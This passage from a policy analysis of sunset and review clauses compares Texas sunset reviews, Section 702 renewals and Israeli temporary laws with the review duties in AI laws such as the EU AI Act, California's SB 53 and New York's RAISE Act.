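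The evidence on whether sunset reviews save money is mixed. A study for Nevada's legislature estimated that the reviews saved Texas about $784 million over 27 years and cost $29 million. South Carolina abandoned its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost much more than the closures saved. March (1982) reports in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981* that Colorado made mistakes in its first five years but eventually ran a cost-effective process. Jonathan Waller's 2009 dissertation compared state spending per person and found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance. That result is consistent with the Texas estimate, because average savings of $29 million a year would be hard to detect in the total spending of such a large state.

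#### The Texas commission's record

Texas has one of the most developed sunset review systems. Its Sunset Advisory Commission consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, and reviews most state agencies about every 12 years. According to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 while moving or merging their work. Together these are about 16 per cent of the reviews.

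In 2025, for example, legislators let the Texas Lottery Commission expire and moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, where it continued. Reviewers had found that the commissioners were often passive and had no clear plan for the lottery's future.

The Texas legislature has enacted 80 per cent of the commission's recommended changes to state law since 2001. This is good evidence that legislators use the reviews, but weaker evidence that the reviews improve the law, because the figure is the commission's own and the commission can raise it by recommending what legislators will accept. Nobody knows how many of the changes would have passed without the reviews.

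Baugus and Bose think state legislators keep sunset reviews mainly because the reviews give them power over the governor. Most state legislators work part time, while the governor's appointees run the agencies all year. Legislators could threaten an agency's budget, but that may mean cutting a whole department, and few people believe they would do it. An expiry date lets them threaten one agency alone. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said a legislator had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed his vote. If Parker was right, the deadline helps legislators obtain information, though they may use the deadline to pull the agency towards their own preferences rather than to find out whether the agency works.

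### The Texas medical board in 2017

Even the Texas system could not keep unrelated disputes out of a renewal. In 2017 five agencies needed new laws to stay open: the medical board and the boards that license psychologists, social workers, counsellors, and marriage and family therapists. They regulated more than 200,000 jobs, according to Community Impact's *State agencies depend on sunset legislation to stay alive* (2017), and without the medical board no new doctor could get a licence.

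The renewal was uncontroversial. But in the last days of the regular session, a group of conservative House members blocked the House's version before a procedural deadline, leaving the Senate's version as the main way to pass the renewal. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, presides over the Senate. On 24 May he said he would not move the bill unless the House agreed to a strict cap on local governments' revenue and to his bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use, according to Whittaker (2017), whose account in *Lege Lines* is openly hostile to Patrick.

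The House had already accepted weaker versions of both measures. It tried to bypass Patrick by adding the renewals to two other bills, one of which extended a task force on the deaths of pregnant women and new mothers. The Senate rejected the additions, and the session ended on 29 May with the agencies' future unsettled. Because the legislature would not normally meet again until 2019, only the governor, Greg Abbott, could bring it back in time.

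Abbott called a special session for July and put the renewals first on a list of 20 items. He said other bills could pass once legislators had approved the renewals. The Senate then rushed through the bills it had blocked in May, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Lege Lines* (2017). By the end of the session, legislators had renewed the agencies and passed about half of Abbott's list, including new restrictions on abortion.

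Patrick won neither of his original demands. The two chambers could not agree whether property tax increases should require voter approval at 4 per cent or 6 per cent, and the House never voted on a bathroom bill. Opposition from business made it easier for the House Speaker, Joe Straus, to refuse, according to The Texas Tribune (2017). But by withholding the renewal, Patrick got a second session in which to try, and conservatives got laws that might otherwise have waited two years.

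None of this bargaining concerned the medical board's performance. Legislators extended all five agencies only to September 2019, so the commission had to review them again. Yet in the same regular session they had passed 17 other sunset bills, which contained 80 per cent of the commission's proposed changes to the law, according to preliminary figures from the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Legislators later merged the functions of four of the five agencies under a single council, after the commission's staff found backlogs in licensing and complaint investigations.

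Using the renewal as political leverage therefore delayed the review but did not end it. The staff had a permanent job and a schedule, and their findings were still useful after the political dispute ended. Texas also gives an abolished agency a year to wind down with its full powers, so the medical board would not have closed on the day its term ended.

### Congress can pay without reviewing

Expiry dates attract some attention in Congress. The political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argue in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012) that members give programmes short terms partly so that Congress has to return to them, and that expiry dates help explain which subjects it takes up and when. This fits Gersen's finding that expiring laws constrain many committee chairs. Neither finding shows that members learn much once a subject is on the agenda.

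Congress sometimes keeps funding a programme after its authorization expires, without revisiting it at all. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 count found 512 such cases. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire during that year. The 2024 count was similar, with 491 expired authorizations tied to $516 billion in funding, according to the National Taxpayers Union.

These figures establish only that Congress failed to pass new authorizations, though they are often taken as proof that it neglects its programmes. A committee can hold a year of hearings and then fail to agree on a bill, and the committees that control spending also look at programmes every year. The figures do undermine the belief that a date in the statute is enough to produce a renewal. If funding continues after the date, members can put off the work indefinitely.

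Congress considered an approach closer to the states' in the 1970s. Members introduced more than 70 sunset bills in the 1975–1976 Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Congress never enacted a general sunset law, so each federal deadline depends on its own statute, and no office like the Texas commission prepares for all of them.

### Do end dates help bad laws pass?

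Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates in security law help create the lasting excess they are supposed to prevent. Legislators who worry about civil liberties ask for an expiry date, get it, and vote for a law that might have failed without their support. In her account, Congress does not correct the law when the date arrives. She also thinks supporters of sunset clauses overlook how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

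Israeli legislation offers some support for the first half of her argument. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, found that government bills with sunset clauses passed at a significantly higher rate than government bills in general. They also found examples of Israeli governments using a temporary term to overcome objections or avoid scrutiny by parliament, the press and the courts. The higher rate does not prove that sunset clauses helped the bills pass, because governments may add them to urgent or narrow bills that would have passed anyway.

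Temporary laws have become common in Israel. They made up 3.49 per cent of the laws passed by the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, and 15.41 per cent of those passed by the nineteenth, according to Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017). Shomrim's *The political turmoil* reports that the next Knesset, which sat from 2015 to 2019, passed 100 temporary provisions among 625 laws.

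Scholars often recommend temporary laws as experiments, in which legislators try a rule, measure the results and then decide. Bar-Siman-Tov studied how the Knesset uses temporary laws and found a large gap between that theory and what legislators did. He also found that most of the laws had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislators nearly always renew them. A legislature can therefore use end dates to get rid of laws, but a high rate of expiry is not evidence of careful review, because a law can expire without a vote, a hearing or a report.

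Lauenroth rejects Berman's account of why bad security laws pass. He thinks Congress overreacts after an attack whether or not a law has an end date, and that a sunset clause is often a sign that members know they may be overreacting. His examples are two permanent laws authorizing military force, the 2001 law against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and the 2002 law against Iraq. Presidents cited the 2001 law nearly 40 times to justify force against groups in countries such as Niger, Somalia and Yemen.

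Those examples show that Congress can write an overbroad security law without a sunset clause, but not that the clause never changes a vote. Only one House member voted against the 2001 authorization, so it did not need a sunset clause to pass, whereas Berman's argument concerns laws that need the support of doubtful members. Lauenroth is more convincing about what happened next, because Congress found the permanent laws very hard to change.

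In 2020 both chambers passed a resolution to limit military action against Iran, by 55 to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House. President Trump vetoed it. The next year the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 authorization, but the Senate never voted on it. Lauenroth argues that if the authorization had been about to expire, the same House votes would have ended it. That assumes members would have voted the same way. Some may support a repeal because they expect the Senate or the president to stop it, and would be more cautious if their vote decided the outcome.

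### Does a deadline improve the debate?

Lauenroth's main evidence for better debate comes from the renewals of Section 702. He searched *Lawfare*, a website on national security law, for article titles containing "Section 702". He found five in 2018, all about the renewal that January, and 27 in 2023, when the power was next due to expire.

This measure of the debate is rough because it counts titles on one website for specialists and compares only two years. Evidence that FBI analysts had misused the power was also in the news in 2023, and it would have produced articles even if the law were permanent. Lauenroth accepts that leaks, official investigations and reports of abuse usually start these debates, and that a coming deadline makes people take them more seriously.

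His case is stronger on secret information. Before the 2024 renewal, the government declassified what he calls an unprecedented number of documents, including opinions of the surveillance court and assessments of how officials searched the data. Two oversight boards also published long reports in 2023. Members of Congress can learn more from these documents and reports than from articles. Officials wanted the renewal, so they had a reason to release what helped them, but the court and the outside boards also supplied material that embarrassed the FBI.

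He also argues that Congress could add privacy protections only because the power was expiring. The House passed the 2018 renewal by 256 to 164 and the 2024 renewal by 273 to 147. Neither majority reached the two-thirds needed to override a veto of the same protections in a separate bill. But these were votes on whole packages, and some members who voted no because they thought the protections were too weak might well have supported them in a separate bill. The totals therefore understate how many members wanted some reform.

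Berman wrote before several of the renewals that support Lauenroth's view. Berman's account fits the unchanged renewal of 2012 well, but the reforms of 2015, 2018 and 2024 less well. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* suggests that Congress might have left the bulk collection of phone records alone without the 2015 deadline, though a court ruling that year also pushed Congress to act.

Lauenroth and Berman disagree in large part because they judge renewals by different tests. Lauenroth asks whether people debated the law openly and whether Congress changed it. Berman asks whether Congress corrected the excess. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 arguably passed Lauenroth's test but failed Berman's, because the same bill added rules for the FBI and widened the surveillance power.

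### Contested laws attract end dates

Legislators are more likely to put a sunset clause in a law that is already contested, because an expiry date helps win over doubters. Those laws would probably attract more hearings and amendments even if they were permanent, so comparing them with permanent laws can overstate how much review the deadline causes. Researchers call this a selection effect.

A made-up example shows how large it can be. Suppose a legislature passes 100 contested laws and 100 uncontested ones, and puts end dates in 80 of the contested laws and 20 of the uncontested ones. Suppose also that end dates have no effect on review, and that legislators seriously review half of all contested laws and a tenth of all uncontested ones.

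| | With an end date | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Contested laws | 80 | 20 |
| Uncontested laws | 20 | 80 |
| Contested laws reviewed | 40 | 10 |
| Uncontested laws reviewed | 2 | 8 |
| Total reviewed | 42 | 18 |

In this example, end dates have no effect on the rate of serious review, but someone who compared the totals would conclude that they more than double it.

The same effect complicates the evidence on the other side. Legislators give some laws an end date because the problem is temporary, such as a flood or a single year's budget gap. Those laws expire on schedule, so their expiry isn't evidence that anyone judged them a failure. Many of the expired laws in Israel could be of this kind.

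State sunset reviews avoid part of the problem. In 2010 ten states reviewed all of their statutory agencies on a preset schedule, so uncontroversial agencies were reviewed along with controversial ones. But states chose whether to adopt sunset laws. Daniels found, on two of three measures, that states usually slow to try new policies were among the quickest to adopt them. He suggests that legislatures with plenty of professional staff needed sunset laws less. A simple comparison between states with and without sunset laws would therefore also compare weak legislatures with strong ones.

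A better study would follow the same kind of agency before and after a state introduced end dates, or compare agencies whose end dates a legislature had set by lottery. Without a study like this, researchers can observe what happens at deadlines but can't tell how much of it the deadlines cause.

### Lobbying at every renewal

The people who know most about an expiring law are often the people who profit from it. Kysar has argued that expiring tax provisions invite repeated lobbying. A company whose tax break lasts two years has to keep asking for it, unlike a company with a permanent one, so legislators who value its donations and attention have a reason to keep the term short. Congress created a research tax credit with an end date in 1981 and kept extending it until making it permanent in 2015.

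Baugus and Bose expected the main purpose of state sunset reviews to be helping legislators seek favours. They reasoned that legislators with this aim would want partisan committees and party leaders to control the process. Of the 25 states with enough information, five had committees more partisan than the legislature as a whole, four involved party leaders, and only one did both. Baugus and Bose concluded that some legislators do use reviews to seek favours, but that the reviews do not exist for that reason.

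Their test is indirect because they did not measure donations or lobbying before and after a review. State boards are also a poor comparison for tax breaks, because a board of electrologists has little money to spend on its own survival, while a federal tax credit can be worth a great deal to a single company. The lobbying problem could be serious in Congress even if it is minor in most states.

Lobbyists can also use a renewal bill to add provisions they want. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups have used must-pass sunset bills to make state agencies larger instead of more efficient. It wants legislators to remove the rule that makes these bills must-pass. That change would leave interest groups with less to gain from the bills, but it would also give agencies less reason to cooperate with the review.

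An AI law up for renewal would probably attract lobbyists on both sides. Developers might want to end an audit requirement, and the firms that sold the audits would want to keep it. Legislators would hear two accounts of how the audits had worked, which might not happen with a tax break. But both accounts would come from people with money at stake, so legislators would still need independent evidence.

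### What serious reviews have in common

Legislatures that review expiring laws seriously tend to have people whose job is to do it. Kearney found that all the states that dropped their sunset laws except Illinois had weak capacity for this work, usually because part-time legislators had little professional help. Alabama's legislature took on far more reviews than it could handle and did few of them properly. The states most attracted to sunset laws often had the most trouble carrying them out.

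Texas limits how many agencies it reviews at once and starts each review early. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has about 30 staff and reviews about 22 of the 131 agencies on its schedule every two years, according to its *What does “Sunset” mean?*. Each agency first writes a report on its own problems. Staff then spend three to eight months interviewing officials, asking the public for complaints and comparing other states. State law sets the questions staff must answer, beginning with whether the agency is still needed.

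The staff publish their findings before the politicians decide anything. The commission then holds a public hearing, waits about a month and votes on each recommendation. After the votes, lawyers turn the results into a bill. Legislators can still ignore the evidence, but everyone else can see it.

The law must also have been in force long enough to produce evidence. A Texas agency typically has 12 years between reviews. Even a large staff would have little to examine after the one year that Utah first gave its AI office, or the three years in the June 2026 draft.

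Outside pressure matters too, particularly for secret programmes, as the leaks and court opinions on surveillance showed. Much of what AI developers know about their models is also confidential, so a review of an AI law would be limited by the reviewers' access to incident reports, audit findings and the people who wrote them.

It is harder to tell whether the threat of expiry is necessary. James Broughel, who studies regulation at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told Kansas legislators that officials often do not take reviews seriously without that threat. In *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas*, he also says that sunset reviews tend to run smoothly and cause little uncertainty, though the Texas legislature's experience in 2017 may count against this. Most of the evidence from the states cannot settle whether the threat is necessary, because it comes from reviews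 that had an expiry date attached.

Texas offers one exception, because its commission also reviews a few bodies that cannot expire, such as the authorities that manage rivers. In its latest round it examined four of them, found weak planning and contracting, and ordered all four to improve. The staff evidently did not need the threat of abolition to find problems or issue orders. The commission's published record does not show whether river authorities comply as readily as agencies that could be abolished.

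## AI laws that must be reviewed but do not expire

The European Union's AI Act has no expiry date. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. It bans a short list of practices, sets safety duties for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and regulates general-purpose AI models. To keep the rules up to date, legislators gave the European Commission a long schedule of reviews.

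### What the Commission has to review

The schedule appears in the European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of the provision.

| Subject of the review | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | 2025 | Every year |
| High-risk areas, transparency rules and the supervision system | August 2028 | Every four years |
| Powers and resources of the AI Office | August 2028 | No |
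| Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | August 2028 | Every four years |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | August 2028 | Every three years |
| The Act as a whole | August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | August 2031 | No |

The Act sorts most high-risk uses into eight areas, and each year the Commission considers whether to change the uses listed within them. It does not have to consider adding a ninth area until 2028. That year it must also review whether national authorities have enough money and staff and what fines they have imposed. In 2029 it must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act.

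After a review of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals to amend this Regulation". The Commission decides whether a proposal is necessary. It must take account of the views of the European Parliament and the Council, but under the EU treaties it is normally the only body that can propose a law. If it sees no need for change, neither the Parliament nor the Council has to vote.

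The Commission also reviews some of its own work. It will judge whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has enough power. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would assign part of this kind of review to an outside body, the Government Accountability Office.

### A power that renews itself

The Commission can change some details of the Act without a new law, by adopting delegated acts. It can add, alter or remove high-risk uses within the eight areas. It can also raise or lower the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, whereas the official in charge under the FRONTIER Act could only raise that Act's thresholds. The Commission cannot use delegated acts to ban a practice, which takes a new law.

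Article 97 gives the Commission these powers for five years at a time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, kept that term for the original powers, which began on 1 August 2024. It also added two new powers that run from 27 July 2026. At the end of each term, the powers are "tacitly extended for periods of an identical duration" unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the term ends.

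The Commission must report by around 1 November 2028 on how it has used the original powers. Parliament and the Council then have until around 1 May 2029 to object. If neither does, the Commission keeps the powers until 2034.

The Commission's delegated powers renew by default, so they cannot lapse just because legislators are too busy to act. If Parliament or the Council objected, the Act would stay in force, but the Commission could no longer update the Act's lists. The yearly reviews would probably stop too, because Article 112 requires them only until the term of the delegated powers ends.

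Either Parliament or the Council can revoke the powers at any time during a term, though delegated acts already in force would remain valid. Either can also block a new delegated act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to revoke the powers or block an act, the same kind of rule that revived the EU's exemption for message scanning in July 2026.

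The first review of the whole Act is due in August 2029, three months after the deadline for opposing an extension of the delegated powers. Parliament and the Council may therefore have to decide on the next five years of those powers before they see the review.

### The first yearly review

The Commission was due to finish its first yearly review in August 2025. That June it postponed the work to the autumn because it was busy with the rules for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It did not adopt the report until 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the original deadline.

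The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on consultations with member governments, 547 responses to a public consultation and 3,791 incidents from a database compiled mainly from news stories. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. Officials examined roughly 1,100 of the incidents in more detail, and two thirds of these concerned practices that the Act banned or might need to ban.

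Most of the governments that responded thought it was too early to change either list. The Commission largely agreed and proposed no change to the high-risk uses. It marked several subjects for further monitoring, including chatbots that offer emotional support. Most of these chatbots fit none of the listed high-risk uses, but the Commission wanted to see first how the existing rules worked in practice.

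The public consultation is weaker evidence for keeping the lists unchanged than it appears. Slightly more than 10 per cent of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20 per cent proposed changes to the high-risk uses. The Commission treated people who skipped these questions as satisfied with the current lists, although some may have had no opinion.

The delay also made the report out of date, because the incidents it covered ended in May 2025, almost a year before publication. The Commission wrote that it could judge the bans properly only after they had applied for at least a year, but they had applied for more than 15 months when it adopted the report. It had a stronger reason for not fully assessing the high-risk duties, which had not started, and enforcement of the bans, which would not start until August.

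#### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The review found one serious gap. The Act did not ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Digital Omnibus added a ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The timing suggests that the review did not lead directly to the change in the law. Lawmakers and governments were already pushing for the ban in March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. Negotiators reached a deal on the Omnibus on 7 May, almost two weeks before the Commission adopted its review.

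The work on the review may still have helped. By March the Commission had told a member of Parliament in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, which made it harder to argue that a new ban was unnecessary. But public anger about the images and a bill already in progress probably mattered more than the duty to write a report.

The second yearly review is due in 2026. It should be more informative, since the rules on enforcing the bans have applied since August.

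### Review duties in other AI laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and "make recommendations about whether and how to update" them, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law.

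The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and it accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. It has to consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could check this. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, gives no end date for the duty.

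Only the legislature can change the definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general change them by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. So even if the department concluded in January that the law's computing threshold misses dangerous models, the threshold would stay the same until a majority of legislators voted to change it.

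The department does not have to judge whether the risk plans make anyone safer. This omission is important because, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Two other yearly reports, on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, also start in 2027 and may supply some of the missing evidence.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on developers from 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will "make annual reports to the Governor and Legislature", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Unlike California's technology department, the New York department can respond to some problems itself, because the law lets it adopt regulations after taking public comments. Large developers also pay part of the cost of administering the law, which should make the office less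 dependent on yearly budget negotiations.

South Korea and Japan have looser arrangements. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the science minister to draw up a national AI plan every three years. A new plan can change the government's priorities but not the statute, which only the National Assembly can amend. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use, and sets no penalties for companies. Under its supplementary provisions, the government must re-examine the law in light of international trends and social changes, and act if it finds that necessary.

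| Law | Regular duty | Who can change the rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yearly review of bans and high-risk uses | The Commission for high-risk uses, Parliament and the Council for bans |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly recommendations on three definitions | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yearly report to the governor and legislature | The regulator for some details, the legislature for the rest |
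| South Korea's AI Basic Act | National AI plan every three years | The National Assembly |
| Japan's AI law | Review as conditions change | The Diet, Japan's parliament |

California and New York have not yet produced their first reports, and South Korea's law is less than a year old. For now, the EU's single review is the main evidence of how review clauses work in AI law.

### When a start date becomes the deadline

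A permanent law can still create a deadline if its rules have not started to apply, because anyone who wants to avoid them needs a new law to pass before the start date.

#### The EU's postponement

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards and official guidance to comply, and each country needed authorities to enforce the duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records that much of this preparation was late.

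| Preparation | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| National supervisory authorities | August 2025 | Several countries had still not named theirs in July 2026 |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | August 2025 | Draft in September 2025, no final version by July 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | Draft in May 2026 |

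The guidelines on high-risk systems mattered most because, without them, many companies could not be sure whether the duties covered their products. Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* (2026) notes that the law had required both an explanation and a full list of practical examples.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties. Under its plan, they would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the eight areas. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties for those uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

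The approaching date made the Omnibus nearly a must-pass bill. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about which regulated products the Act should cover directly, according to Mondaq (2026). Talks failed on 29 April, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have applied.

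Along with the postponement, the Omnibus banned sexual deepfakes, gave the AI Office power to inspect and fine companies, and moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into a separate safety law. It also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Some of these changes had little to do with the missing standards.

In the earlier audit example, a default of stricter rules helps supporters of regulation. The Omnibus fits this pattern only partly. Supporters of stricter rules won the deepfake ban and a stronger AI Office, but many of them also disliked the default. Duties without standards or authorities in place would have been costly to follow and hard to enforce, so these supporters had little to gain by refusing a delay.

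The European Union's postponement of the high-risk duties will permanently exempt some systems. The duties do not cover a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its developer later makes significant changes to its design. Under the new dates, a hiring tool first sold in early 2027 can avoid the duties for as long as its design stays largely the same. Under the old dates, it would have had to comply from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

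The postponement also weakened the reviews, because the Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties without changing the review dates in Article 112. The Commission's first large review, due in August 2028, would have drawn on two years of experience with the listed high-risk uses. It will now draw on eight months, and the duties for AI in regulated products will start on the day the review is due.

#### Colorado's law that never started

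Colorado passed one of the first broad American AI laws in May 2024. It would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

Colorado legislators tried and failed to amend the state's AI Act in their 2025 session. Governor Jared Polis called them back that August, mainly to close a gap in the state budget, and they tried again. Talks between consumer groups, technology companies and other businesses broke down, so legislators postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026 instead. In 2026 they replaced the law before it took effect.

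The August 2025 delay was much like a stopgap extension, and it led to another round of bargaining a few months later. But a stopgap extension keeps an expiring law's protections in place, while the delay left people who wanted protection from biased systems without it.

New York also rewrote its law before it applied. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article nine months before the start date, so companies had time to prepare for the final version.

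South Korea's AI law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Companies still have to comply during that time, and officials can see which rules cause problems before they fine anyone.

Legislators made all these changes before there was any evidence of the rules' effects, which is too early for a review clause to help. EU legislators at least knew that the standards were late, but those in Colorado were arguing over predictions, much as they had when they first passed the law.

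### Reports without a forced vote

The main advantage of a review clause is that missing the date does little immediate harm. While the Commission was nine months late with its report, the EU's bans stayed in force and no company lost a legal protection. Nobody could demand a concession for letting the report go ahead. But when Congress missed its renewal dates, chemical security inspections stopped and companies sharing cyber threat information lost legal protection.

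Because these laws stay in force whether or not they are reviewed, the review is easy to neglect. The Commission put off its first one because other work seemed more urgent, and it faced almost no consequences. A law can set a deadline for a report, but if the report is late or leaves out the difficult questions, legislators can usually only complain.

Even a prompt and honest report does not change the law by itself. In the audit example, sceptics still block any increase unless new evidence persuades them that the current law is too weak. A review clause therefore helps more when legislators disagree because they lack information than when they disagree because they have different goals.

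The Digital Omnibus shows that a permanent AI law can still be amended. The EU went from a proposal to an amended law in about eight months, which is fast by its standards. But legislators were under pressure to finish because rules were due to start applying in August 2026, and that pressure will be gone once all the rules apply. Anyone who wants changes after a later review will have to persuade legislators to reopen the Act when they could just as easily leave it alone.

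The EU has partly solved this problem for its list of high-risk uses, because the Commission can act on its own findings through a delegated act. New York's regulator has some of the same freedom. California's technology department has none. If legislators ignore its first report, the law only requires it to write another the next year.

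## Ways to keep the review and soften the deadline

Legislatures have tried several designs that fall between a review clause and a sunset clause, mostly in fields far from AI.

### Transition clauses

A transition clause prevents a sudden stop, as Section 702's has done since June 2026. But that clause keeps each court order in force until the order's end date, so the length of the protection depends on when officials last went to court. Drafters could easily fix this weakness.

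In 2024 the surveillance court reportedly approved a new one-year certification on 5 April, two weeks before the power was due to expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024). If Congress had let the power lapse, collection could have continued for about 50 weeks. After the 2026 lapse it could continue for about nine months. If the last approval had come eleven months before the deadline, the agencies would have had one month. Officials who expect a difficult renewal therefore have a reason to get a new certification just before the deadline, which removes most of the pressure on Congress. A fixed period, such as three months, would cover a short delay, and officials could not lengthen it by choosing when to seek approval.

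An AI law would need a broader clause than Section 702's, one that also covers models released after the deadline, because a clause limited to existing models would protect less as developers replaced them. The clause should also preserve legal protections for auditors and developers, as Section 702's does for companies that help with surveillance.

A short transition would also give legislators less room to ignore the first date, as they did with Section 702.

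### Renewal unless Congress objects

Another design continues a law automatically unless the legislature votes to stop it. The European Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act renew this way, and either Parliament or the Council can stop the renewal on its own. American legislators would find it harder to object, because a president who wants the renewal could veto their objection. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overrule an official's decision under an existing law only by passing a new law and sending it to the president.

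Congress used this design to end the 2011 debt limit standoff. The limit rose by $400 billion at once, by $500 billion in September and by $1.2 trillion in January 2012. Congress could block the last two increases by passing a resolution of disapproval, but that would probably have required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*. The House passed such a resolution on 14 September 2011, but the Senate did not act on it, according to Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary*. The design let House members vote against more borrowing without risking a default.

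The procedure in the Budget Control Act of 2011 applied only to that act's debt-limit increases and no longer has any effect, as Budget Counsel's *BCA 2011 (Contents)* notes. Congress included a similar procedure in the deal that ended the 2013 debt-limit standoff.

#### The Gephardt rule

The House had an older way to avoid a separate vote on the debt limit. In 1979 Richard Gephardt, a Missouri Democrat, proposed a rule that tied the limit to Congress's annual budget plan. When both chambers adopted the plan, the House clerk prepared a resolution setting the limit at the level the plan required, and the House treated that resolution as passed. The Senate still had to vote on it, and the president had to sign it. The Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Legislation* (2023) counted the results.

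| The Gephardt rule, 1980 to 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Years in which the House had the rule | 33 |
| Years in which it produced a resolution | 17 |
| Resolutions that went to the Senate | 20 |
| Resolutions that became law | 15 |
| Resolutions that became law with no separate House vote | 10 |

Congress enacted 57 changes to the debt limit in those years, and the rule let the House avoid a vote on fewer than one in five of them. The Congressional Institute's *The Gephardt Rule* (2022) concludes that the rule worked in its early years but has not been especially effective in the last two decades. The rule depended on a budget plan, and in 16 of the 33 years Congress adopted none or the House suspended the rule.

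The House could also repeal the rule on its own. New Republican majorities did so in January 2011 and January 2023, months before they used the debt limit to demand spending cuts. The 2011 disapproval procedure was more durable because it changed the default outcome in law, which one chamber could not reverse alone.

The main objection to automatic renewal is that it lets legislators avoid responsibility. The Wilson Center's *Fiscally Unaccountable Debt-Limit Maneuver Puts House on Autopilot* makes this complaint about the Gephardt rule. It matters more for an AI law, because a real vote is much of what supporters of sunset clauses want. In the audit example, automatic renewal leaves the law at 6, as a permanent law would, so Congress would gain little beyond an occasion to hold a debate.

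Drafters would also have to choose the trigger carefully. The 2011 increases began with a certification by the president. If an AI law's renewal also required a presidential certification, a president who disliked the law could end it by doing nothing.

### A guaranteed vote

A fast-track procedure puts a bill on a timetable that its opponents cannot extend. The committee must release the bill by a set day, debate has a time limit, members cannot amend it, and the Senate can pass it by simple majority. Congress created such a procedure for trade agreements in 1974. A similar procedure for a sunset clause would guarantee a vote on a clean renewal, meaning a bill that changes only the end date.

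A guaranteed vote would help in some disputes and not in others.

| Renewal | What stood in the way | Effect of a guaranteed vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical security programme, 2023 | One senator's objection and a full calendar | Congress would almost certainly have renewed it |
| 2015 cyber law, since 2025 | A committee chair | Congress would probably have renewed it |
| Section 702, June 2026 | Majorities against the bills in both chambers | The power would probably still have lapsed |

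A guaranteed vote prevents a minority from blocking a renewal that most members support. It does not help a renewal that lacks a majority, and arguably it should not. The last extension of Section 702, for example, lacked even a simple majority in the House.

The procedure would keep Congress from adding new rules when it renews a law, which is how it has added most of its privacy rules for Section 702. A statute could allow votes on a short list of amendments, such as those an outside reviewer recommends, but legislators would then fight over which amendments to list.

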